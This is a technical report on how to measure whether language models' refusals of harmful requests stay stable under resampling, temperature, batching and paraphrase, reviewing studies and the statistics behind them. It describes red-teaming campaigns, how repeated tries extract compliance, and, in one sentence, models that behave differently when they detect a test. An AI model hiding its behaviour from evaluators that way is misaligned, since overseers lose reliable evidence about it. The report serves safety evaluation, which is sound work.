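# Evidence standards for claims that a language model's refusals are stable when inputs vary

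## What it means to say that refusals are stable

Companies that offer large language models as assistants train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for instructions for making a weapon or for a stranger's home address. Calling those refusals stable means that the model keeps refusing when the user tries again, rephrases the request or switches language, or when the request reaches a busier server. Developers make this claim about their products, researchers test it, and parties to lawsuits argue over it. The evidence nearly always comes from collecting responses, labeling them and reporting a percentage. Whether that percentage supports the claim depends on what "stable" means, and people use the word in at least four different ways.

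In this report, a *request* is what a user asks for, regardless of wording. A *variant* is one version of that request in a particular wording, format or language. A *response* is one of the model's outputs for one variant.

### Refusal, partial compliance and compliance

A *judge* labels each response as a refusal if the model declines to help, partial compliance if it helps only in part or with heavy caveats, and compliance otherwise. The judge can be a person, a classifier or another language model, and all three sometimes mislabel responses.

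Phrases like "I can't help with that" are an unreliable sign of refusal, because a model can say it refuses and then give the answer, or provide something harmless instead without mentioning a refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore label each response by whether it delivers all of the requested output, a recognizable part of it, or none. They gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found full compliance in 17% of cases, partial compliance in 4%, and non-compliance in 77%. In the remaining 2%, a safety filter blocked the request, so there was no response to label.

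Labelling schemes disagree most about responses that fall between refusal and compliance. If a model answers half of a request and declines the other half, *WildGuard* (2024), a set of open moderation tools, labels the response a "selective refusal" and counts it as a refusal. The two-label rubric in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) counts the same response as compliance if the answered half contains harmful details. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, uses "partial compliance" only for general information that nobody could act on, and groups it with the refusals. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) adds a fourth label for irrelevant or nonsensical output, which does not fit under compliance, partial compliance or refusal.

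These conventions substantially change the measured stability. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each. When responses were labeled as refusal, partial compliance or compliance, the label changed at least once for 24.9% of prompts, averaged over the models. Merging partial compliance with compliance lowered the figure to 17.8%, and merging it with refusal lowered it to 11.4%. The responses were the same in all three calculations, so more than half of the prompts whose label changed had switched only between refusal and partial compliance.

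Partial compliance isn't always a failure either. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give high-level, non-operational help where its predecessor o3 had learned either to answer or to refuse. A lower refusal rate in such a model might reflect more harm or more help given safely. The rate alone can't distinguish the two, so Yuan and colleagues graded safety and helpfulness separately. Stability in such a model should mean that its output stays within the policy, whether or not it refuses.

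### How a model samples a response

At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, then repeats the process with that token added to the text. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how much the draw favours the top scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

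If the next token at temperature 1 opens a refusal with probability 0.90 and an answer with probability 0.10, those probabilities become roughly 0.99 and 0.01 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token. The random seed sets the starting point of the random number generator, so repeating a run with the same seed should repeat the same draws. In practice, even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical text, because arithmetic on graphics processors can vary slightly between runs.

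A model refuses a given harmful request with some probability, and each response is one sample. A tester who runs each request once at temperature 0 learns how the model behaves at that setting, which may not be the one users get.

### The kinds of input variation

Inputs can vary in five ways that matter here, ordered from the one where it is clearest what a fair sample of the variation would be to the one where it is least clear.

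The easiest case is sending the same text again. The population is the set of responses the model would give to that text at a fixed temperature, and anyone with access to the model can sample from it as many times as their budget allows.

Serving conditions can also vary while the text stays the same. A provider's server usually processes requests from many users together in a batch, which users neither choose nor see. The size and make-up of the batch can alter the rounding of the arithmetic enough to change whether the model refuses when the decision is close. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, found that such changes were real but rare, occurring in about 0.16% of the cases in his first experiment after he checked candidate changes by hand.

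Testing whether refusals are stable under rewording requires someone to judge whether two texts ask for the same thing. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI give an example where this is hard. Two prompts sought the same technical figures for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused outright the one that began "Tell me how to", which the researchers describe as slightly more explicitly malicious. Before counting results, testers have to decide whether a difference like this shows an unstable refusal or a correct reading of intent.

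Changes of format or language depart further from the original text, for example by translating the request, writing it in code, putting it in the past tense or placing it inside a role-play. Testers cannot sample these variants at random because no complete list exists, so they choose a set, and their result applies only to that set.

The last case is deliberate search, in which a person or program reads each response and chooses the next variant to get closer to compliance. Because the variants are not sampled, a claim that refusals are stable under deliberate search needs its own kind of argument.

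### Four claims that share one word

When someone says a model's refusals are stable, they may mean any of these:

1. High average: the refusal rate, meaning refusals divided by the responses counted, is high.
2. Steady average: the refusal rate does not move between conditions.
3. Steady label: each request gets the same label every time. The usual measure of failure is the flip rate, the share of requests whose label changes at least once.
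4. Clean set: no variant in a stated set yields compliance.

The table shows how easily a model can have one of these properties without another. Each invented model gets 100 harmful requests, each in two wordings, A and B, and responds once to each wording. "High" means at least 90% refusals overall.

| Behaviour of the model | Refusals in A | Refusals in B | High average | Steady average | Steady label | Clean set |
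|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the same 5 requests both times | 95 | 95 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Complies with 5 requests in A and 5 others in B | 95 | 95 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Refuses everything in A, complies with 10 requests in B | 100 | 90 | yes | no | no | no |
| Complies with everything | 0 | 0 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Never complies, but often gives partial help | 60 | 40 | no | no | no | yes |

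The model that complies with everything is perfectly stable in two of the four senses, so stability is of little use as a safety claim unless the claim also includes how often the model refuses. If every request keeps its label, the average stays the same. The average can also stay the same when labels change, as in the second row, where ten requests change label and the changes cancel out.

Real measurements also show that a model can refuse more often than another and still be less stable. In Larsen's data, Gemma 3 12B had the lowest refusal rate of the four models, 78.5%, and also the lowest flip rate, 18.4%. Qwen3 8B had the highest refusal rate, 92.5%, and a flip rate of 27.7%. Choosing between these two by refusal rate would favor Qwen, even though Gemma had the lower flip rate.

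An average can stay steady while individual labels change, as one of Kadadekar's experiments shows. Over 14,250 records, he varied which other requests shared a batch with the tested one. He found no shift in the average, although the experiment could only have detected a shift of about 4.7 percentage points or more. But 31 individual labels flipped, 28 of them in the unsafe direction. Both findings belong in a report, because quoting only the null result would mislead.

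Li and colleagues also report that refusal patterns stayed "highly stable" when they collected responses again from 13 of their models, with a correlation of 0.977 between collections. They correlated how often each model's refusals contained features such as an apology or a moral judgement. The average style of refusals was therefore steady, but individual requests could move from refusal to compliance without changing that average much.

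Requiring the same label every time also becomes a stricter standard as the number of responses grows. If each response to a request has a 2% chance of getting a different label from the usual one, the chance of at least one flip is about 10% over five responses and about 33% over twenty. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of repeats are therefore not comparable, and a low flip rate from three repeats is weak evidence of stability.

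One advantage of the clean-set claim is that a finite set can be tested in full. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) takes a similar approach to arithmetic. It looks for the largest problem size up to which a model makes no errors, because a sample of problems with a good average score may miss isolated failures. The paper warns that even problems below this limit are not absolutely safe, and for critical uses it recommends measuring with several prompts and taking the lowest result. Similarly, a refusal set that passes with one test per variant has been shown to be clean only for those sampled responses.

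### What a count can show

A refusal rate from a sample is an estimate of the rate one would get from unlimited sampling. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the study, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. For a proportion $\hat p$ observed in $n$ independent responses, a common choice is the Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

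Small samples give very wide confidence intervals. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) used ten prompts to test defences against harmful fine-tuning (further training on harmful examples). Their best result was five refusals out of ten, for which they report an interval of 24% to 76%. With 500 refusals in 1,000 responses, the interval would have been about 47% to 53%. They also trained and tested the same configuration twice and got refusal rates of 20% and 40%.

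The case that matters most for stability claims is the one in which nothing went wrong. If the true rate of compliance is $p$, then $n$ independent responses contain no compliance with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model refuses all 300 requests in a test, the 95% upper bound on its compliance rate is about 1%. A service that receives a million such requests could still comply with nearly ten thousand of them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the research arm of a security vendor, applies the same calculation to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, and gets a bound of 0.57%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts, and lowering it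 to 0.01% takes nearly 30,000. A model that complies once in a thousand times would refuse every AdvBench prompt in 59% of runs. All the models that Akram and colleagues tested refused ten prompts out of ten before the attack, which is compatible with a compliance rate as high as 26%.

The formula assumes independent responses. Thirty requests in ten wordings each do not count as 300 independent tests, because wordings of the same request tend to get the same result. The bound also applies only to the unit the tester counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a harmful result for 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 responses, but the card did not report how many were harmful. A reader can calculate an interval for the share of prompts, 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per response, which is the rate users encounter.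 For a single request, even twenty refusals in a row are compatible with a 14% chance of compliance on the next try.

More importantly, the bound covers only the population that the tester sampled. If a model refuses every harmful request in English and grants every one in Welsh, testing it on 300 English requests will produce a perfect score but place no limit on its failure rate in Welsh. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one distribution provides no evidence about another without an assumption linking the two. She also measured how much distributions can differ. On a text-similarity scale, prompts from two common benchmarks scored about 0.18 with one another and under 0.06 with 9,089 real user queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, while the benchmarks imitate attackers, so the gap does not prove that the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of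 no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question.

### When someone goes looking for a failure

When an expert sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each to the previous response, the prompts are not independent samples. Kaur treats the whole campaign as one trial, so putting $n = 100$ into the formula above would be a serious error in the developer's favour.

A failed campaign is stronger evidence of safety the better the campaign separates weak models from acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign would break 90% of models that have the weakness and 10% of models that are acceptably safe. Its failure divides the odds that the model is weak by nine, since $(1-0.9)/(1-0.1) = 1/9$. If the same campaign would also break 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. Kaur does not claim that any published method achieves these rates. Estimating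 them requires trying the campaign on a model known to have the weakness, and she writes that laboratories often have such models but almost never report the result. Even then, a model that behaves differently when it detects a test would make the campaign look more thorough than it was.

A search that finds a variant the model complies with is easier to interpret than one that finds none. One confirmed compliance refutes the claim that no variant in the searched set makes the model comply, but it does not show how often an ordinary user would get the same result.

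Any figure for refusals depends on four choices. Researchers choose how to sample, including which requests and variants to use, the temperature and serving set-up, and how many responses to collect per request or variant. They decide how to judge the responses, including how to classify partial compliance. They also decide whether blocked requests and unreadable responses stay in the denominator. Finally, they decide whether to report only an average or also the flip rate, the raw counts and an uncertainty interval.

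## Repeating the same request: seeds, temperature and batching

The simplest test of whether refusals are stable is to send the same text many times. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B), using four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) and five random seeds at each temperature. That gave 20 responses per request from each model, or 70,080 in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled all of them and agreed with a second model judge on 89.1% of the responses that both labeled.

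None of the four is a frontier model. They have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Larsen cautions that larger or closed models may behave differently. The source of the requests is also unclear, because the first version of the paper, from December 2025, names the BeaverTails dataset, while the October 2026 version names AdvBench and HarmBench.

### The stability index and the flip rate

Larsen summarizes the responses to each request with a Safety Stability Index. If $n_c$ of a request's $N$ responses have label $c$, then

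$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

One request for copyrighted content got 2 refusals, 11 partial compliances and 7 compliances, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses share a label.

Like the flip rate, the index measures only agreement, so a model that always complies scores a perfect 1.0. A model that refuses nineteen times and complies once scores 0.95, and so does one that refuses nineteen times and gives one cautious half-answer. These two results are very different for a safety claim, so a tester who publishes the index should also publish the counts of refusals, compliances and partial answers.

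The flip rate was about 18% for Gemma and 26% to 28% for the other three models. Only 10.2% of requests were unstable by Larsen's threshold, so in most of the requests that flipped, at most four of the 20 responses differed from the usual label. The average flip rates under the three labeling rules were 24.9%, 17.8% and 11.4%. The 11.4% figure is the most relevant to a claim about harm. It counts partial compliance as refusal, so it is the share of requests that got full compliance at least once but not every time.

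Instability rose with temperature. Across five seeds, 7.8% of requests changed label at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Neither figure is comparable with the pooled 24.9%, which comes from twenty responses per request.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested four models on 90 requests, with up to 100 responses to each. The failure rates of GPT-4o, Gemma 3N E4B and Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8. Broadwater measured the average while Larsen measured whether individual labels changed, so the two findings are compatible. The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, failed less often at higher temperature, with its failure rate falling from about 8% to 3%. But Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure, and 6.1% of this model's responses at temperature 0 were gibberish, so most of its failures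 at that temperature were not compliance.

The least stable requests in Larsen's data mostly involved copyright, such as those for song lyrics or passages from books. Llama sometimes refused these requests, sometimes gave part of the text with a disclaimer and sometimes gave all of it. Requests with words like "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable than others. A single flip rate for all 876 requests is therefore a poor guide to any one category. A developer who claims that a model reliably refuses to help with weapons needs a flip rate for weapons requests, and a critic can't refute that claim with a pooled rate when much of the flipping comes from requests for song lyrics.

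### How much of the variation came from the judge

Some of the flips came from the judge rather than the model, and Larsen found a way to measure part of this. At temperature 0, a model sometimes produces byte-identical text for all five seeds, so any difference in the labels given to those five copies must come from the judge.

Llama produced five identical responses for 643 requests (73.4%), and the judge gave mixed labels to one of those sets. Qwen 2.5 produced five identical responses for 154 requests (17.6%), and the judge gave mixed labels to nine of those sets (5.8%). At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 were therefore due entirely to the judge labeling identical text inconsistently.

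Nine is a minimum, because the check can't detect judge noise when the responses differ. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would give mixed labels to about 51 of them, well over half the number of flips. That extrapolation is rough, because the 95% interval around 5.8% runs from about 3% to 11%, and requests that get identical responses may be easier or harder to label than the rest. Even so, Qwen's flip rate at temperature 0 is weak evidence about the model until someone separates judge noise from variation in the model's responses.

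Larsen ran this judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably added to the noise. A judge at temperature 0 would likely be more consistent, and labeling each distinct text only once would ensure that identical responses get the same label. He could not run the check on Qwen 3 or Gemma. The low noise on Llama's responses doesn't show that noise was also low on theirs, since the same judge was far less consistent on Qwen 2.5's.

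### Why a majority label is the wrong target

Larsen recommends collecting at least three responses per request. He bases this on a test in which he treated the majority label of 20 Llama responses to each request as the ground truth. He then drew some of those 20 at random and checked whether their majority label matched it. One response matched for 92.5% of requests, three for 95.1%, ten for 97.8% and all twenty for 100%.

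The last figure had to be 100%, because drawing all 20 responses recreates the ground truth, as Larsen notes in the October version. Overlap with the ground truth also inflates the figures for smaller samples, since a sample of ten contains half of the responses that define the right answer. A fairer test would compare each sample with the majority label of a separate set of responses.

A fairer test would still have the wrong target. Suppose a model complies with a request 5% of the time and refuses otherwise. Three responses will have a majority of refusals with probability

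$$0.95^3 + 3(0.95)^2(0.05) \approx 0.993$$

but a user who tries ten times will get at least one compliance with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

So a majority-vote test would almost always classify the request as refused, even though a moderately persistent user has a 40% chance of getting what they asked for. The table gives the same calculation for other compliance rates.

| Chance of compliance per response | Majority of 3 is "refused" | At least one compliance in 10 | At least one compliance in 100 |
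|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.97% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 99.3% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 89.6% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 64.8% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Collecting more responses doesn't help if the tester still reports only the majority result. If a model complies 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 responses is compliant, but the majority will almost certainly be refusals, so the tester would discard any evidence of failure.

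A majority is the right target when a product generates several responses and acts on the majority, as Larsen suggests for high-stakes decisions, because that is the result users get. A majority also describes a model's typical behavior well enough. But for a claim that the model won't comply, testers should count compliances. If the model complies with a request 5% of the time, testers need 59 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one compliance. With three responses, they would see none 86% of the time.

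Larsen estimates how quickly a persistent user would succeed. He found at least one full compliance in 454 of the 3,504 possible pairs of a request and a model, or about 13%. For those pairs, the median expected number of tries was two, and 69% yielded compliance within five. These figures describe pairs in which refusals fail easily. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 responses will comply, and the calculation will then exclude that pair.

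The evidence on newer models is less direct. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that use tools over many steps, so a run involves much more than one request and one response. Every model tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, had more failures with each added run, though some increase is inevitable when counting any failure across runs. *BLINDSPOT* also checked whether a first refusal lasted. GPT-5.6 Sol initially refused in 81% of adversarial runs and went on to fail in about 5% of those, compared with 27% for the older GPT-4o.

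### Why temperature 0 doesn't fix the output

At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to fewer than a fifth of Larsen's requests, even though there is no random draw and the seed should have no effect. The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the response then builds on a different word.

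Rounding makes the output vary only when the software adds the numbers in a different order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarizes an argument by He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that the order may change with the batch size, even though the calculation often gives the same result every time for a given batch. Fixing the seed doesn't solve this, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also explains.

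*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment that ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B at temperature 0, alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output differed from the solo run at token 58. In the three larger batches, it matched the solo run. The experiment shows that batching can change the output, but one prompt isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

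In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), researchers repeated runs at temperature 0 on a fixed set of prompts. Only 12% to 58% of the responses were byte-identical, and the labels changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. The changes in the two directions nearly cancelled, and the study's main harm measure moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 across four to eight repeats per model. The researchers treat differences within that range as too small for their test to resolve. A difference of 0.03 between two models in such a test might disappear in the next run.

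### A paired test of batching

Kadadekar asked whether batching affects refusals more than other behavior. His paper, accepted by a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, combines four studies, all run at temperature 0.

He first tested three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters locally, which produced 31,410 scored records. He ran the same prompts under different batch conditions and compared the labels. Some prompts tested safety, for example with harmful requests. Others tested capability with ordinary questions about knowledge and reasoning, and these served as a control. If batching disturbed all output in the same way, labels in both groups should change about equally often. He found that 0.51% of safety labels changed, compared with 0.14% of capability labels.

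Much of that difference disappeared when a reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as when the automatic scorer counted a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate of 0.16% is close to the uncorrected 0.14% for capability. Only one person did the review, so it is unknown how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

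Kadadekar then extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so the pattern from the three small models did not generalize. The direction of the changes did not generalize either, with 159 labels moving from compliance to refusal and 81 moving the other way. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% depending on the model. This share correlated strongly (0.909) with how often the model's text changed at all, but had no detectable association with the type of safety training. Pattern-matching rules scored the responses without the kind of manual review that had rejected 73% of the candidates in the local test, so the true rates may well be lower.

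In a third study, he varied which other requests shared the batch. It found no shift in the average, but 28 of the 31 individual flips were in the unsafe direction. The lack of a shift is weaker evidence than it looks, because he could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that requests had shared a batch.

To test whether batch-dependent arithmetic causes flips, Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had seemed to flip, using the same type of hardware. With the standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, 22 labels and 25 texts changed. With a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch, no labels or texts changed. Since the texts were identical, this result doesn't depend on the scorer's accuracy. The test is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused these flips, but it doesn't show how common they are, because Kadadekar chose cases that had seemed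 to flip before.

All four studies compare each prompt with itself across conditions, which makes such small effects measurable. Requests differ enormously in how likely a model is to refuse them, and that variation hides a small effect if each condition uses different requests. Suppose a model refuses 90% of 1,000 requests sent one at a time and 89% of 1,000 different requests sent in batches. The standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so the one-point gap could easily be due to chance.

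Now suppose the tester sends the same 1,000 requests both ways, and batching turns 12 refusals into compliance and 2 compliances into refusal. The gap is again one point, but the 986 requests that kept their label no longer add noise. If batching had no systematic effect, each of the 14 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time. This is an exact form of McNemar's test, one of the tests that Kadadekar used.

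Pairing still leaves ordinary run-to-run variation in the result. A tester who runs the prompts twice under the same condition can measure that variation and check whether changing the condition adds to it. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch settings and software that the deployed service uses. His results cover small models at temperature 0, and he does not extend them to very large models or large production clusters.

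### Estimating rare compliance

Repeated sampling can estimate how often a model complies with one particular request, or how often it complies across many requests. Extra responses per request help much more with the first. Kaur gives the standard correction for the second. If each request gets $m$ responses, and $\rho$ is the correlation between responses to the same request, then $n$ responses carry roughly as much information as

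$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Broadwater collected 9,000 responses per model at temperature 0, with 100 for each of 90 requests. If the correlation were 0.9, which is plausible when many responses are near-copies, the 9,000 would be worth about 100. For the comparison of temperatures, Broadwater calculated intervals by resampling whole requests, which avoids this mistake.

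Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took far more samples per request in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent each of 313 harmful requests to five open models, once at temperature 0 and 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. The requests were plain, with no attempt to trick the models. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful response.

| Model | One response at temperature 0 | 10,000 responses at temperature 1.0 |
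|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of two models also depended on the number of responses. Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 responses per request the order had reversed.

These percentages are sensitive to judge error. If the judge wrongly labeled one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, a model that never complied would still appear to comply at least once with 63% of the requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that model judges make mistakes. To support a claim about events this rare, someone would have to read the responses that the judge flagged.

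Ten thousand responses per request is also too expensive for most tests, so Angell and colleagues use a statistical method called importance sampling. They sample from a modified version of the model that complies more often, then correct for the modification. If the modified model produces a certain harmful response 1,000 times as often as the original, that response counts as one thousandth of a compliance. In symbols, with $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ as the probabilities of response $x$ under the original and modified models, and $h(x)=1$ for harmful responses and 0 for others, the estimate from $k$ responses is

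$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

This method could estimate compliance rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas ordinary sampling would find no compliance in 95% of samples that size. But if the original model sometimes complies in a way that the modified one almost never does, a sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a researcher or litigant who can only use a company's public service can't apply it.

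Even checking such methods is hard. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares a different technique with the one from Angell and colleagues. One of its tests estimates how often a very small model writes toxic stories, using ordinary sampling to get a reference value of 0.00124%. That value comes from 1,048,576 samples, which works out to 13 toxic stories. With so few events, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly half the reference value to nearly twice that value.

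*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of using a small number of tries to predict what share of requests will yield compliance after a large number. The average compliance rate isn't enough to predict this. If a model complies with every request 5% of the time, nearly all requests will yield compliance within 100 tries. If it always complies with 5% of requests and never with the rest, the average is also 5%, but the share stays at 5% however many times each request is tried.

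Feng and colleagues therefore assume that each request has its own compliance rate, and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They estimate the parameters from $n$ tries per request. If $S_n$ is the share of requests with at least one success in $n$ tries, the prediction for a larger number $N$ is

$$S_N \approx 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

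For example, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 1$, the average compliance rate is 4.8%. About 13% of requests would get at least one compliant response within 10 tries, 23% within 100 and 31% within 1,000. If every request had the same 4.8% rate, 99% would get one within 100 tries.

In experiments that used deliberate attacks, researchers used results from 100 tries to predict results for 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The researchers stress that the parameters are specific to one set of requests and one testing procedure, so the prediction may fail if either changes.

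The same limit applies to forecasts about untested requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) sampled 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 where compliance was very rare, and used smaller sets of queries to predict the highest compliance rate of any query in larger sets. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether that rate would exceed 50%.

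## Rewording a request without changing its meaning

People rarely word the same request identically, so even thousands of responses to one wording don't show how a model responds to others. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. They conclude that an estimate for a single wording is a poor proxy for behavior after deployment.

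Testing this means writing several variants of each request, showing that they ask for the same thing, and comparing the labels.

### ParaGuard: harmless requests in several wordings

In *When Safety Blocks Sense*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) looked for cases where a model answers one harmless prompt but refuses a close paraphrase. They built ParaGuard, a set of roughly 10,000 prompts that are all supposed to be harmless, so every refusal counts as an error. Their findings concern false refusals and do not apply to harmful requests. A model could answer an innocent question that mentions poison, refuse a paraphrase of it, and still refuse every request for help with poisoning someone.

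Anonto and colleagues sampled 2,000 prompts from three existing benchmarks and generated five variants of each. The rewrites replaced words, changed the register, made sensitive keywords softer or harsher, or rephrased the whole prompt. Each variant then had to pass three automatic checks. Its sentence embedding (a list of numbers representing the text's meaning) needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original's. Its character overlap with the original could be at most 0.90, which removed near-copies. It also had to meet a limit on a combined safety-risk score.

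They sent the prompts to Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT models at temperature 0 and labeled a response as a refusal if it contained an expression such as "sorry" or "cannot". This rule would count "Sorry to hear that, here is what to do" as a refusal. Rigid scoring can also make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks and found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from the scoring method, and that it shrank when a language model judged the answers. They did not study refusals, but keyword matching has the same weakness.

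### What the confusion measures compute

For each refused prompt $r$, Anonto and colleagues find the five answered prompts with the most similar embeddings. They search all the answered prompts and set no minimum similarity at this step, so some of the five may be variants of a different request. Each pair of a refused prompt $r$ and an answered prompt $a$ gets a confusion score:

$$\mathrm{CS}(a,r) = 0.4\,D + 0.1\,P + 0.5\,L$$

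$D$ is the average distance between the model's embeddings of matched tokens in the two prompts. $P$ is the average difference in the model's next-token probabilities. $L$ is the difference in perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts a text), rescaled to between 0 and 1. The refused prompt's score is the average over the five pairs.

Three measures summarize these scores for a model. The Confusion Index is their mean, the Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth is the standard deviation.

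All three terms in the formula grow as the two prompts look less alike to the model. If a model refuses a prompt but answers a copy with one word changed near the end, most people would call that a glaring inconsistency. Yet all three differences would be small, and so would the score. A high score may instead mean that the answered prompts were not close paraphrases. The flip rate, here the share of original prompts whose variants get mixed labels, would measure inconsistency more directly.

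The two Llama 2 models had a Confusion Index of about 0.75 and a Confusion Rate of 48% to 50%. Mistral's models refused only 4% to 5% of prompts, but a substantial share of those refusals scored above the threshold. Qwen 3 8B refused about as often as Mistral 7B and had a Confusion Rate near zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results resembled Llama's and GPT-4o mini's resembled Qwen's, while o3 refused more often overall but had a lower Confusion Rate than Llama.

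Anonto and colleagues conclude that how often a model refuses and how consistently it refuses are separate properties. This is plausible, and Larsen's comparison of Gemma and Qwen also suggests it, but the Confusion Rate is weak evidence for it. Llama's scores average about 0.75, so a threshold of 0.75 splits them roughly in half. Their standard deviation is only 0.028, so small changes to the threshold would change the rate a lot. If the scores are approximately normal, a threshold of 0.78 would lower the rate to about 14% and one of 0.72 would raise it to about 86%. Anonto and colleagues chose the threshold and the weights by searching over settings. The distances also depend on how each model arranges its embeddings, so part of the gap between Llama and Qwen may be unrelated to refusals.

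A different problem with a breakdown for Mistral 7B is that it is based on few refusals. The Confusion Rate was 28% for refusals of risky-looking paraphrases (about 5 of 18, going by the published group sizes and refusal rates) and 59% for refusals of safe, close ones (about 19 of 32). The highest rate, 64%, comes from about 9 of 14 refusals in a group that Anonto and colleagues describe as having drifted in meaning.

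### Showing that a variant keeps its meaning

A similarity score is easy to compute and applies the same standard to every variant, but it mostly measures whether two texts share a topic. "Which painkillers are safe to take with alcohol?" and "Which painkillers are unsafe to take with alcohol?" share almost every word but have opposite answers. In a test of refusals, changing one such word may turn a request the model should answer into one it should decline.

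Safety classifiers are sensitive to wording too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports how Llama Guard 3, a model that screens conversations for harmful content, scored different ways of phrasing a refusal. The average scores were all close to the top of the scale, but for every paraphrase listed, the score on at least one prompt differed from the original sentence's score by more than 0.94. A classifier like this could reject a good variant.

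Researchers can also restrict the rewriting. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses synonym substitution and grammatical rules designed to preserve a sentence's truth conditions. *Say It Another Way* (2025) starts from a catalog of minimal changes and validates the results with human annotators and automatic checks. Small edits are easier to defend than free rewriting, but they cover less of the variety in how people write.

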